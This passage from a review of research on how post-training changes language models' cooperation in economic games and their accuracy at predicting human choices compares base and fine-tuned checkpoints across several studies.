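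In the donation and public goods games, by contrast, every contribution adds to the group's total. With the donation payoffs described above, a group that gives 54% of the time earns an average of 2.32 points per player per round, and one that gives 10% of the time earns 2.06. Liu and colleagues found that models from both post-trained stages earned less on average than the base models in these two games, even though the prompts asked players to earn as many points as possible in the long run. This complicates the explanation that post-training simply makes models better at pursuing a stated goal. The post-trained models may have tried, unsuccessfully, to follow the instruction by protecting their own points each round.

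Post-trained models responded more to the payoffs than base models did. In the public goods game, the researchers lowered each player's return on a contributed unit from 0.8 to 0.4. This triples the contributor's net loss, from 0.2 to 0.6 units, and in a group of three it cuts the group's net gain from 1.4 units to 0.2. The base average fell only from 60 to 57%, while the SFT average fell from 43 to 34% and the final average from 42 to 31%. In the assurance game, as the premium for success over the safe option shrank from large to tiny, the base average stayed the same and the final average fell by about 12 percentage points on a fitted line.

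### Three kinds of base model

The results for individual lineages show that few of the base models chose at random, although the averages across lineages were near 50% and did not vary with the payoffs. The table gives cooperation rates at the base, SFT and final stages, averaged over the payoff settings with forty visible rounds.

| Lineage and later training | Donation game (%) | Public goods game (%) |
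|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (DPO) | 100, 10, 5 | 100, 38, 36 |
| DeepSeekMath (mathematics) | 96, 9, 4 | 99, 36, 4 |
| Tülu-3 (DPO) | 89, 14, 6 | 98, 38, 30 |
| Zephyr (DPO) | 48, 27, 15 | 48, 54, 89 |
| InternLM2 (RLHF) | 42, 31, 35 | 37, 39, 46 |
| OLMo-3 (DPO) | 2, 0, 1 | 10, 7, 13 |
| Nemotron (RLHF) | 1, 4, 3 | 16, 53, 41 |

The seven base models gave 54% of the time on average in the donation game, but none gave at that rate. Three almost always gave, two almost never did, and two gave a little less than half the time.

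The base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu-3 account for the whole decline in the public goods game. In the other four lineages, the average contribution rate rose from 28% in the base models to 47% in the final checkpoints. In the donation game, the rate still fell without those three, but by much less, from 23% to 13%. Liu and colleagues calculated that differences between lineages explain 91% of the variation in the gap between SFT and base models in the public goods game, while differences in payoffs explain only 9%.

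The three highly cooperative base models probably did not understand the games. SmolLM2's base model cooperated more than 99% of the time in all five symmetric games, yet its average claim in the traveler's dilemma was 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. A habit of nearly always picking the first label could produce both results. In *The Memory Curse*, contributing had the label A0 in the public goods game, while the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma was A3. If *CoopShift* kept this order, a model with this habit would look perfectly generous in the first game and extremely cautious in the second. If this explanation is right, the drop from 100 to 5% in the donation game mostly reflects the loss of the habit and is weak evidence of a change in generosity.

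InternLM2's base model came closest to random choice. It cooperated between 35 and 46% of the time in all five games, and its choices almost didn't change with the payoffs. Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr, cooperated about 50% of the time in the donation, public goods and volunteer's games, but 63% in the resource game and 73% in the assurance game, so the rules had some effect on its choices.

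The base models of OLMo-3 and Nemotron distinguished between games. Both donated in about 1 or 2% of decisions in the donation game, where keeping the money always pays more in a single round. In the assurance game, where joining pays if the others join, they joined at least 96% of the time. OLMo-3's base model also volunteered less as the cost rose, from 83% of the time when the cost was an eighth of the benefit to 30% when it was seven-eighths. This is strong evidence that a base model can read payoffs and act on them without instruction tuning.

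These two lineages offer the fairest test of whether training reduces cooperation, and the effect varies by game. Contributions in the public goods game rose slightly in OLMo-3 and more than doubled in Nemotron. Giving in the donation game stayed close to zero. Volunteering fell from 57% to 37% in OLMo-3 and from 91% to 58% in Nemotron. In the assurance game, both went from nearly always joining to joining about 69% of the time. The trained copies seem to have become worse at relying on each other. Greater selfishness would not explain the drop in joining, because a selfish player who expects the others to join should join as well.

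Post-training does not guarantee that a model responds sensibly to incentives either. In the resource game, DeepSeekMath's final checkpoint held back about 9% of the time when the temptation to take more was weakest, about 35% at two intermediate levels, and 9% again when it was strongest. A player who weighed the temptation would not produce this pattern, which may instead come from some accidental feature of the numbers in the prompt.

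### A stronger reaction to the past

The main claim of *CoopShift* is that longer records reduce cooperation more in post-trained models than in base models. Averaged over the six yes-or-no games, showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 in final checkpoints. Most of the added decline is already present at SFT.

Cooperation fell with the longer record in all seven lineages at both post-trained stages, and the fall was larger than the base model's in six of the seven. The size of the added decline is less certain than its direction. With seven lineages, the 95% interval for the added decline at SFT is roughly −13.7 to −0.2 percentage points, which barely excludes zero. The further 2.8 points between SFT and the final checkpoints could easily be chance.

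A feedback loop between partners could explain the decline. If one player fails to cooperate once, the other may stop cooperating in response, which gives the first player a reason to stop as well. When the prompt shows only the last two rounds, the lapse drops out after two more rounds and the players may start cooperating again, but when it shows the last forty, the lapse and every response to it remain for forty rounds. Liu and colleagues suggest that post-training may shift the balance between withdrawing and restoring cooperation, and they point to similar declines among people who contribute slightly less than their partners in public goods games.

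This loop can start only if a player reacts to its partner. A base model that picks the same action 99% of the time doesn't react, so its cooperation cannot unravel. The cooperation rate of SmolLM2's base model did not change with the longer record, while that of its SFT checkpoint fell by 16 percentage points. In this lineage, SFT may have mainly made the model's choices depend on the game for the first time, rather than made it less willing to cooperate.

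OLMo-3 better supports the paper's conclusion because its base model already responded to payoffs. With the longer history, the base model's cooperation rose by 1.7 percentage points, while the SFT checkpoint's fell by 13.5. In InternLM2 and Nemotron, the base models already cooperated less with the longer history, by 7.6 and 6.0 points respectively. Post-training increased that drop to almost 20 points in Nemotron and reduced it to less than 3 in InternLM2.

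Self-play results are harder to interpret because each checkpoint creates its own history. In another test, the researchers therefore gave SFT and final checkpoints the same saved records from public goods games, sometimes hiding the past actions and results. When the instructions described a 99% chance of another round, contributions were lower with the history visible than with it hidden, by 16 percentage points at SFT and 22 in the final checkpoints. Both stages therefore react to earlier play even when their own behavior did not determine it. When the instructions announced a final round, showing the history lowered contributions by 16 points at SFT and 12 in the final checkpoints. The evidence that these instructions change the gap between the stages is weak, because the interval for that change includes zero. The test did not include base models, so it can't show whether SFT created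 the reaction.

### One-shot decisions and repeated play

In the one-shot public goods game, final checkpoints contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than SFT checkpoints, but in repeated play with forty visible rounds, they contributed 0.8 points less often. Testing only single decisions would therefore give a more favorable picture of the last stage of training than testing repeated play. The table shows the final checkpoints' lead over SFT checkpoints in percentage points.

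| Game | One-shot | Repeated, forty visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 |

The shift was most consistent in the volunteer's dilemma, where the final checkpoint lost ground to SFT in all seven lineages. In the public goods game, the final checkpoint's one-shot lead was larger, but results varied far more in repeated play. DPO raised Zephyr's contribution rate from 54% to 89%, while mathematics training lowered DeepSeekMath's from 36% to 4%. Without DeepSeekMath, the final checkpoints would have kept an average lead of about 4 percentage points. It is therefore more accurate to say that later training moved lineages in different directions than to say that its benefit vanished.

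These differences also make "alignment" a poor name for the cause. DeepSeekMath's last stage, which used rewards for mathematics, produced the largest fall of any lineage in the public goods game. The DPO lineages range from a rise of 35 percentage points in Zephyr to a fall of almost 8 in Tülu-3. The experiment can't separate the effects of the methods because it has only two RLHF lineages and one trained on mathematics, and the SFT examples and base models also differ.

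Many models also give up points when they have nothing to gain. In the test with scripted past records and an announced final round, the checkpoints contributed in 74% of public goods decisions, averaged across the three stages, although contributing could only reduce their own earnings. They probably cooperated more because several of the scripted records showed partners who had always cooperated, and because the models answered without writing a rationale first. Still, the figure for the final checkpoints in long self-play was 37%, so a single result is a poor measure of a checkpoint's willingness to contribute.

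### Seven stages of one lineage

Four of the seven Nemotron checkpoints come from after RLHF. Instruction-following training rewards the model for respecting explicit constraints on its answers. The later stages reward correct mathematics, working code, and software repairs that resemble a reference solution. The table gives average cooperation in the five symmetric games.

| Stage | One-shot | Two visible rounds | Forty visible rounds |
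|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 54% | 46% |
| SFT | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| RLHF | 56% | 58% | 39% |
| Instruction-following | 67% | 64% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 65% | 54% |
| Code | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Software engineering | 62% | 62% | 52% |

SFT sharply lowered cooperation in one-shot decisions but hardly changed it in repeated play. RLHF then reversed the drop in one-shot cooperation but lowered cooperation in games with forty visible rounds. RLHF could therefore appear to make this model more or less cooperative, depending on the version of the games.

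When cooperation rose after the instruction-following stage, the model also became much less responsive to incentives. In long games, worsening the payoffs for cooperating across the tested range lowered cooperation by 12.6 percentage points in the RLHF checkpoint but by only 0.8 in the next one. If the model had become better at pursuing points, it should have become more sensitive to payoffs. The sensitivity returned during the later stages, while cooperation stayed about the same.

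Reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed Nemotron's average cooperation in long games, which rose from 53% to 54%. This suggests that mathematics rewards alone don't explain DeepSeekMath's collapse. The two models differ in size, earlier training and reward design, so the same kind of task may have affected them differently.

The measured effect of post-training also depends on which checkpoint is compared with the base model. When the average includes the trust game, Nemotron's base model cooperated in 54.5% of decisions with forty visible rounds, the RLHF checkpoint in 38.7%, and the released model, after all seven stages, in 54.3%. *CoopShift* uses the RLHF checkpoint for its main comparison and reports a fall of 16 percentage points, but a comparison with the released model would show almost no change. Showing a longer history lowered cooperation by about 10 points in the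 released model and about 6 in the base model, so similar cooperation rates can hide a stronger reaction to past rounds. These figures come from a single model lineage with five runs per setting, and the differences between neighboring stages are often no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

### Trust with two trustees

The trust game in *CoopShift* has one investor with 10 points and two trustees with nothing. The investor must invest all 10 points or keep them all. In one version, investing gives each trustee 15 points, and each can return 7 or keep all 15. The investor ends up with 14 if both trustees return points, 7 if one does, and none if neither does. All three choose at the same time, and the trustees decide what they would do if the investor invested.

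The reported cooperation rate counts the three players equally, so the trustees' choices get two-thirds of the weight. A fall could mean that investors trust less, trustees return less, or both. Because the choice is all-or-nothing, the result also can't be compared with the 51% of their endowment that people send on average in the ordinary trust game.

On this combined measure, both the SFT and final checkpoints scored below the base models on average when forty rounds were visible. The last stage of training had little consistent effect. Final checkpoints cooperated 3.9 percentage points less often than SFT checkpoints in one-shot decisions and 0.2 points more often in repeated play, with large differences between lineages in both cases. The longer record reduced cooperation more in the SFT checkpoints than in the final ones, unlike in the symmetric games.

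Liu and colleagues published Nemotron's averages with and without the trust game, so its trust-game rates can be calculated. With forty visible rounds, the base model chose the cooperative action about 97% of the time. The rate fell to 48% after SFT and 39% after RLHF, then rose to 70% after instruction-following training and ended at 66%. In one-shot decisions, it fell from 70% in the base model to 24% after RLHF and ended at 50%. The base model almost never donated in the donation game, so its 97% doesn't reflect a general habit of choosing the cooperative option. In this lineage, at least, post-training up to RLHF reduced some mixture of trust and trustworthiness, and later stages restored part of it.

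### Chat models without their base models

Many studies test only post-trained models. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) had two copies of a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Jeong calls a trust game, with an 85% chance of another round after each one. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other earned nothing.

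Without instructions to play competitively, two copies of Claude Sonnet cooperated in every round, and two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about 95% of rounds. Copies of two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, also cooperated in every round. With two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, both cooperated in 52.8% of rounds, one betrayed the other in 35.8%, and both defected in 11.3%. Each result comes from ten matches, and with an 85% chance of continuing after each round, a match lasts fewer than seven rounds on average. The Llama percentages are consistent with a total of only 53 rounds, so they are rough estimates.

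Small models running locally cooperated as much as large commercial ones, from which Jeong concludes that the tendency to cooperate is not purely a product of RLHF. That may be right, but these matches can't establish it. Jeong does not specify which checkpoints of the small models played. If they were chat versions, their developers had already trained them to act as assistants, and their cooperation doesn't show what they would have done without that training. The models also differ in their pretraining text and in every later stage of training, so any of these differences could explain why Mistral cooperated more than Llama. Jeong lists a comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model as future work.

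Using a base model from another experiment would not solve the problem. In the donation game of *CoopShift*, Mistral-7B's base model gave in 48% of decisions. Liu and colleagues found that giving in the same game fell to 27% after SFT and 15% after DPO in models trained from it, though contributions in the public goods game rose from 48 to 89%. Comparing the base model's 48% with Jeong's 100% for Mistral 7B would instead suggest that training doubles cooperation. The two experiments differ in the number of players, the payoffs and the instructions, and each of these can change the result by more than the training does.

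Neither experiment includes the dictator game, so there is no base-model figure to compare with the 46.4% that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Tülu-3 lineage, gave in 89% of donation decisions and contributed in 98% of public goods decisions. But it cooperated almost regardless of the rules, which may only reflect a bias toward certain labels. Measuring how much instruction tuning changed Llama's giving would require giving the base model the same $100 to divide and varying the order and wording of the possible amounts.

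## Which checkpoints predict what people do

The amount a model gives when asked to play the dictator game can differ from the amount it predicts when asked what people would give. For example, a model that gives away half of its $100 might correctly predict that people give about $28. A player who strictly followed game theory would keep everything, and would predict people badly if it assumed they did the same.

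A prompt for predicting a person's choice in a game can look much like a prompt for playing it. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. Their standard prompt explains the rules and puts the model in the participant's position. They tested prediction by scoring the model's answer against what a real person did at the same point in the same game.

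### Ten thousand human decisions

Shapira and colleagues collected 10,050 human decisions from four kinds of games. In the bargaining games, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round, and the model has to predict whether a person accepts. In the persuasion games, a seller describes a product over 20 rounds and the person decides whether to buy. The seller profits from every sale, even of a bad product, so buying on the seller's word requires trust. In the negotiation games, the person can accept a price, reject it, or leave to trade with someone else.

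The fourth group, from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), contains ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and ten-round games of "battle of the sexes", in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. In all four groups, people played against language models. Participants in the first three groups did not know this, and those in the fourth knew only that it was possible. The choices to predict are therefore reactions to language models, which may behave less like people than the participants supposed.

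Each prompt ends with an unfinished line of structured text, so the next word should be the decision. Shapira and colleagues calculated the correlation between each model's relative probabilities for the decision words and people's choices. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The model with the higher correlation wins the comparison.

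Two filters remove unreliable comparisons. One drops a pair of models from a group of games if either model puts, on average, less than 80% of its probability on the decision words. The other drops a pair if both models have correlations below 0.3. Of 480 possible comparisons, 235 remain.

| Games | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
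| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

Without the filters, base models still win more comparisons than they lose, but the ratio falls from almost ten to one to about four to one (380 wins and 100 losses). The comparisons are also not fully independent, because 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models and all the pairs are tested on the same human decisions.

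The individual correlations show how much prediction changes, which a count of wins does not. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose chat version gave away 46.4% as dictator, the correlation with people's choices falls from 0.45 for the base model to −0.03 for the chat model in bargaining, and from 0.41 to −0.15 in the repeated matrix games. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's choices, but the chat model's probabilities are almost useless for predicting them. For Llama-3-70B, the chat model's correlation in bargaining is −0.36, so it tended to favor accepting where people refused.

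The gap between base and post-trained models grows with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation is 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Larger models are usually better at following a conversation, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the post-trained models' poor predictions.

### Prompt format and wording

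In the main comparison, only the post-trained models receive the markers that separate turns in a chat, which could put them at a disadvantage. Shapira and colleagues therefore repeated the test with both models in the same format. Base models won by five to one with plain text and by 5.3 to one with chat markers, a format they had never learned. Format may explain some of the original ratio, but most of the lead remains.

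They also tried 14 wordings of the prompt, and ten gave usable results. Across these ten, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. When the prompt asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, base models won 105 comparisons and lost 3, so the result doesn't depend on the model playing the participant's role.

Base models also predicted better than post-trained models under two other prompts. They won 100 to 6 with a prompt to maximize personal gain and 98 to 4 with a prompt about valuing fairness, compared with 101 to 5 under the standard prompt. If post-trained models predicted badly mainly because they assumed too much kindness, the personal-gain prompt should have helped them. The result is weak evidence against this explanation, because both models in each pair received the new prompt and the win counts don't show whether the gap between them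 shrank.

When the researchers replaced the prompt's structured ending with "Answer:", the probability that base models put on decision words fell from around 90% to below 10%. A researcher who tried only that prompt might conclude that base models can't predict people at all.

### First rounds and single decisions

The base models' advantage disappears when there is no history to predict from. In the first round of the three language-based games, post-trained models win more comparisons than they lose.

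| Games | Round one: base wins, post-trained wins | Later rounds: base wins, post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32, 61 | 82, 4 |
| Negotiation | 33, 39 | 56, 1 |
| Persuasion | 23, 30 | 31, 8 |

Only the lead in bargaining is large enough to be convincing. If the two kinds of model were equally good, chance would produce a lead at least as large as the one in negotiation 28% of the time, and at least as large as the one in persuasion 21% of the time. The reversal in later rounds is much clearer.

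Shapira and colleagues ran a larger test with 2,416 games that people play only once, each with two players and two options. Post-trained models predicted the roughly 93,000 human choices in these games better than base models did in 57 of 71 comparisons, and they were ahead in all 12 types of game. They also predicted better in 62 of 90 comparisons on choices between two lotteries, which involve no other player.

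The result for one-shot games has an unexplained inconsistency. The paper's appendix lists each model's correlation with human choices in these games, and the values range from about −0.13 to 0.16. The usual filter, if applied, would have excluded every pair because no model reaches 0.3. The correlations may come from a different calculation than the 57 wins, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the one-shot result deserves less confidence than the repeated-game result.

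*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar divide, with models' choices resembling people's mostly at the start of a game and drifting away as it continues. In public goods games, people usually contribute less over time, and a simulated conditional cooperator's contribution fell from 48% of its endowment to 7%. Of eleven language models, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three ended where they began, and one contributed less. Even models' first choices do not always match people's, since no model reproduced human giving in the dictator game.

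A model with this upward drift would poorly predict how people play long games if it predicted the same drift in them. However, the post-trained checkpoints in *CoopShift* cooperated less in long games than their base models, so post-training doesn't always cause models to cooperate more than people do.

### Two norms in one explanation

Shapira and colleagues attribute their results to a normative bias towards behavior that raters approve of, which would make models less likely to bluff or retaliate. The models would then be worse at predicting people's choices in repeated games, where people do retaliate, but could be better at predicting them in one-shot games, where retaliation isn't possible. They reject the idea that training damages models in general, because a damaged model shouldn't improve on one-shot games and lotteries.

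The bias was measured by comparing predictions in one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. For the models' predictions, the average correlation was 0.41 after post-training and 0.28 for base models. The post-trained model was closer to equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs.

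But people don't always approve of the equilibrium strategy. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, while a rater who likes cooperative answers presumably favors cooperating. In the $2-for-$5 game, a shift towards equilibrium would make a model less likely to pay, whereas a shift towards what raters like would make it more likely to. A higher correlation with equilibrium is therefore poor evidence that raters' taste for cooperation caused the change.

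In other games, such as harmony games, cooperating is both self-interested and polite, because a player earns the most by cooperating whatever the other does. Post-trained models won 59 of 71 comparisons in harmony games and 57 of 71 in dilemmas. The correlations with equilibrium combine all 12 types of game, so they can't show whether post-training moved predictions in the dilemmas towards defection or cooperation.

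Post-training may also have made models better at reading the payoffs, without biasing them towards either norm. People's choices in one-shot games depend on the payoffs, as does the equilibrium, so a model that reads the payoffs better should come closer to both. In *CoopShift*, post-training often made play more sensitive to payoffs, which supports this explanation.

The lottery results partly support the idea that post-training helps when the base model has trouble with the task. Llama-3.1-8B's correlation with human choices rises from 0.19 in the base model to 0.67 in the chat model. In all five Qwen pairs with at least 32 billion parameters, the base models already have correlations of 0.76 or more, and the post-trained versions do slightly worse. But Yi-34B's correlation rises from 0.48 to 0.82, so size alone doesn't remove the benefit.

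None of these explanations accounts for the collapse in bargaining by itself. Shapira and colleagues break down the results by stakes, discount factors and round, but not by how fair the offer was, which would help explain the collapse. If the post-trained models favored accepting low offers that people refused, their predictions would have missed people's willingness to punish unfairness. If they favored refusing offers that people accepted, their predictions might have reflected a stricter standard of fairness than people's.

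### A broader test with smaller effects

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a much wider range of behavior, comparing base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Their dataset, Psych-201, holds transcripts from 208,021 participants with almost 26 million responses. The experiments cover language, memory, reasoning, learning from rewards, risky choices and economic games.

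Each transcript includes the participant's earlier responses, so a model can use past choices to predict later ones. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the participant's actual response. It is 0.69 if the model gave that response a probability of 50% and 2.3 if it gave 10%, so lower scores are better.

Binz and colleagues report the difference between models as Cohen's d, which divides the average difference in scores by the spread of the scores. By this measure, post-training lowered scores by an average of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are all below 0.2, which is conventionally considered small, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

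A model's scores could get worse because it became more certain, even if its top prediction stayed the same. Suppose that 70% of people cooperate at some point in a game. A model that gives cooperation a probability of 70% has an average score of 0.61. One that gives it 99% has a worse average, 1.39, because it is penalized heavily whenever someone defects. Both models would be right equally often if only their top predictions counted.

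To check for this, Binz and colleagues counted how often each model's most likely answer matched the person's answer on tasks with fixed options. Post-trained models were also less accurate on this measure. Narrower answers may contribute to the gap, but post-training also changes which answer the model ranks first.

Economic games show the smallest loss of any domain. The average loss in the paper's heatmap is 0.06, compared with 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for the psychology of language, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. This seems hard to reconcile with the lopsided results in bargaining and negotiation.

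The choice of games may explain much of the difference. Shapira and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in the repeated games from Akata and colleagues and better in a collection of one-shot games. Psych-201 includes both sets, so an average over them could be close to zero even if each effect were substantial. The gap was also much smaller in the repeated matrix games than in bargaining, at 0.11 in correlation even for the largest models, and Psych-201 does not appear to contain the bargaining data.

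The loss from instruction tuning has grown in newer Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same period. These averages cover all kinds of experiments, so they don't show that newer chat models have become worse at predicting generosity or trust.

Binz and colleagues found that adding details such as the participant's age, nationality and education to the prompts did not help models predict behavior, with effects ranging only from −0.02 to 0.02. Training on human behavior improved prediction. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on an earlier version of the dataset, gained an average of 0.28 on tasks it had not seen. Further training therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people. The outcome depends on what the training rewards, and most developers reward useful or correct answers rather than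 typical human ones.

### How generous GPT-4 expects people to be

The dictator game separates the two norms in normative bias, selfishness and fairness. People on average give more than the selfish optimum of nothing but less than the fair half, so whether a model predicts too little or too much giving shows which norm its predictions lean towards.

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) measured that direction before the large comparisons of base and post-trained models. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, they gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator experiments in 12 countries and asked, for each one, how 1,000 people in that country would choose.

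In one example, people could leave any number of ten $1 bills for a stranger. GPT-4 estimated that out of 1,000 people, 200 would leave nothing, 300 would leave something but less than half, 350 would leave half, 100 would leave more than half but not everything, and 50 would leave everything. If we spread the people in each range evenly over the possible amounts, the average gift is $3.75.

Across the 94 standard dictator games, GPT-4 estimated that people would give an average of 42.4% of the money, while real participants gave 30.6%. It overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 games. In the 41 experiments with full data on the distribution of gifts, GPT-4 correctly predicted peaks at giving nothing, half and everything, but got their sizes wrong.

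| Gift | Real participants | GPT-4's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 overestimated how many people would give everything, which raised its average estimate by about 13 percentage points. It also underestimated how many would split equally, which lowered the average by about 5 points. Its predictions were too generous overall but not too concentrated on the equal split. Preference training may therefore narrow a model's own gifts to half without narrowing its predictions of human gifts in the same way.

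The overestimate was larger in eight games where dictators could also take money from the recipient. GPT-4 predicted that people would give 17.6% on average, but they took 16.7%. In six games where the only choices were to give all or nothing, the researchers changed the verb that described the choice. The share of people who chose the generous option ranged from 5% when the instructions used "boost" to 29% when they used "steal". GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would make people most generous, but its estimates were too high, at 36.8% for "boost" and 55% for "steal".

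Capraro and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's optimism could come from its training text or from RLHF. They could not test either explanation because they had no base version of GPT-4 for comparison. Text about dictator games could make the model optimistic if, for example, it discusses surprising generosity more often than ordinary selfishness.

The published version, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), added GPT-4o and found that it too underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism. *General Social Agents* (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate people in six other dictator games, each offering two divisions labeled "Left" and "Right". People split fairly evenly between the two in every game except one, in which one division was worse for both players. GPT-4o chose "Right" most of the time in nearly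 every game. It may have preferred those divisions or tended to pick that label, but either way it did not reproduce the variety of human choices.

Newer models still mispredict people's choices to varying degrees. *BehaviorBench* (2026) has models predict choices in one game from choices in others. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted choices would have to move to match the real ones. For dictator giving, the distance was 9.7 for Claude Opus 5, 10.1 for GPT-4.1 and 23.8 for Llama-3.3-70B. For the amount sent in a trust game, the distances were 26.4, 21.0 and 35.4, in the same order. The distance is the same whether a model expects too much generosity or too little, so these figures can't show whether newer models share the optimism of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

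### Worse predictions and greater generosity

A model can predict people badly by overestimating their generosity, their selfishness or their consistency. Suppose that people cooperate 80% of the time after a partner has cooperated and 20% of the time after a betrayal. One model predicts 95% in both cases and another predicts 5% in both. Neither model's predictions change with the partner's behavior, so both miss the difference between the two cases. A count of wins based on correlation would treat the models as equally bad, although one overestimates cooperation and the other underestimates it.

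A model can also do well on this measure while greatly overestimating cooperation. If it predicts a 99% chance of cooperation after cooperation and 90% after a betrayal, its predictions have the same correlation with people's choices as those of a model that predicts 80% and 20%. This may help explain why the Llama-3.1-8B base model could track people's choices in repeated games even though, in *CoopShift*, it cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs.

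Binz and colleagues use a score that penalizes both overestimates and underestimates of people's generosity, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. Capraro and colleagues measured the direction but didn't test a base model. The existing results therefore don't establish whether post-training makes a model expect more generosity from people. The probabilities that Shapira and colleagues extracted could answer part of this question. For each pair of base and post-trained models, a researcher could compare the average predicted rates of acceptance, trust and cooperation with the actual rates among people.

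A model that overestimates how generous people are may not be generous itself. In a public goods game, a model that predicts everyone else will contribute might contribute too, or it might keep its money and collect its share of what the others put in.

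## Models trained or steered to be prosocial or selfish

Researchers can test how training affects generosity by training two copies of one model in the same way, on examples that differ only in whether they favor generosity. If the copies then give different amounts, the difference must come from the examples or from chance, and repeating the training with new random seeds shows how much chance contributes. Comparing released models doesn't support this inference because they usually differ in several parts of their training at once, as the checkpoints in *CoopShift* do.

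Comparing two trained copies with each other is also cleaner than comparing either one with the original model. Almost any further training can change how a model formats its answers or follows instructions, and both copies share those side effects.

### Training on a utility function

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on choices that they calculated from a formula. The "rational" version learned the choices of a player who cares only about its own payoff. The "moral" version learned those of a player who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea from Immanuel Kant's ethics. Both players choose the plan x with the highest value of

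u(x) = (1 − κ) · V(x, ŷ) + κ · V(x, x)

V is the player's average payoff. In V(x, ŷ) the partner follows ŷ, the plan the player expects from other people, and in V(x, x) the partner follows the player's own plan. The weight κ is 0 for the rational player and 0.5 for the moral one. The formula doesn't include the partner's payoff, so even the moral player isn't an altruist.

All the training examples came from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other responds. In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 34. Players are equally likely to move first or second, and they expect 33% of others to cooperate when those others move first, 28% to cooperate after the first player cooperates, and 11% after the first player defects.

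Suppose two plans both cooperate when moving first and defect after a defection, but only one, the cooperative plan, repays cooperation with cooperation. Against the expected partners, the cooperative plan earns 49.7 points on average and the other earns 51.2, so the rational player defects. If everyone followed the same plan, the cooperative one would earn 81 points and the other only 62. The moral player gives these two scores equal weight, which yields about 65 for the cooperative plan and 57 for the other, and so cooperates.

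Lu and colleagues trained each version on 400 such examples. Each answer showed the calculation before the choice. In 80% of the examples, they picked payoffs for which the target player would choose differently from other types, such as a pure altruist. The training included no trust or ultimatum games, so the results in those games test whether the training generalizes.

The test games offered only two choices at each step. In one trust game, both players get 30 points if the investor keeps the money. If the investor invests, the trustee can share the proceeds, giving both players 50, or take 80 and leave the investor 20. In one ultimatum game, the proposer can offer an equal split of 100 points or keep 80 and offer 20, and a rejection leaves both players with 10. Each model played 50 sessions with six sets of payoffs per game. The human figures come from 112 people in an earlier experiment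 by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

GPT-4o already invested and split equally almost every time, so moral training had little room to raise either rate. Moral training slightly lowered the rate at which the model returned money. Rational training had the clearest effect, cutting returns from 95% to 55%. A self-interested trustee would never return anything, because sharing earns 50 points and keeping earns 80. The rational version never repaid cooperation in the training game, but it kept the money only about half the time in the trust game.

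The rational version always invested in the trust games, but this isn't evidence of kindness. It predicted that trustees would return money 44% of the time on average, and by its own forecasts, investing was profitable in five of the six games. Self-interest can also explain its equal offers. It predicted that a partner would accept an 80–20 split only 32% of the time, which makes that offer worth about 32 points to the proposer, compared with 50 for an equal split. A self-interested model can therefore look as trusting and fair as its moral counterpart.

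The low acceptance rates are harder to explain. Under both formulas, the responder should accept every offer, because even the worst one, 15 points, is better than the 10 points left after a rejection. The rational version still rejected that offer every time, and the moral version almost every time.

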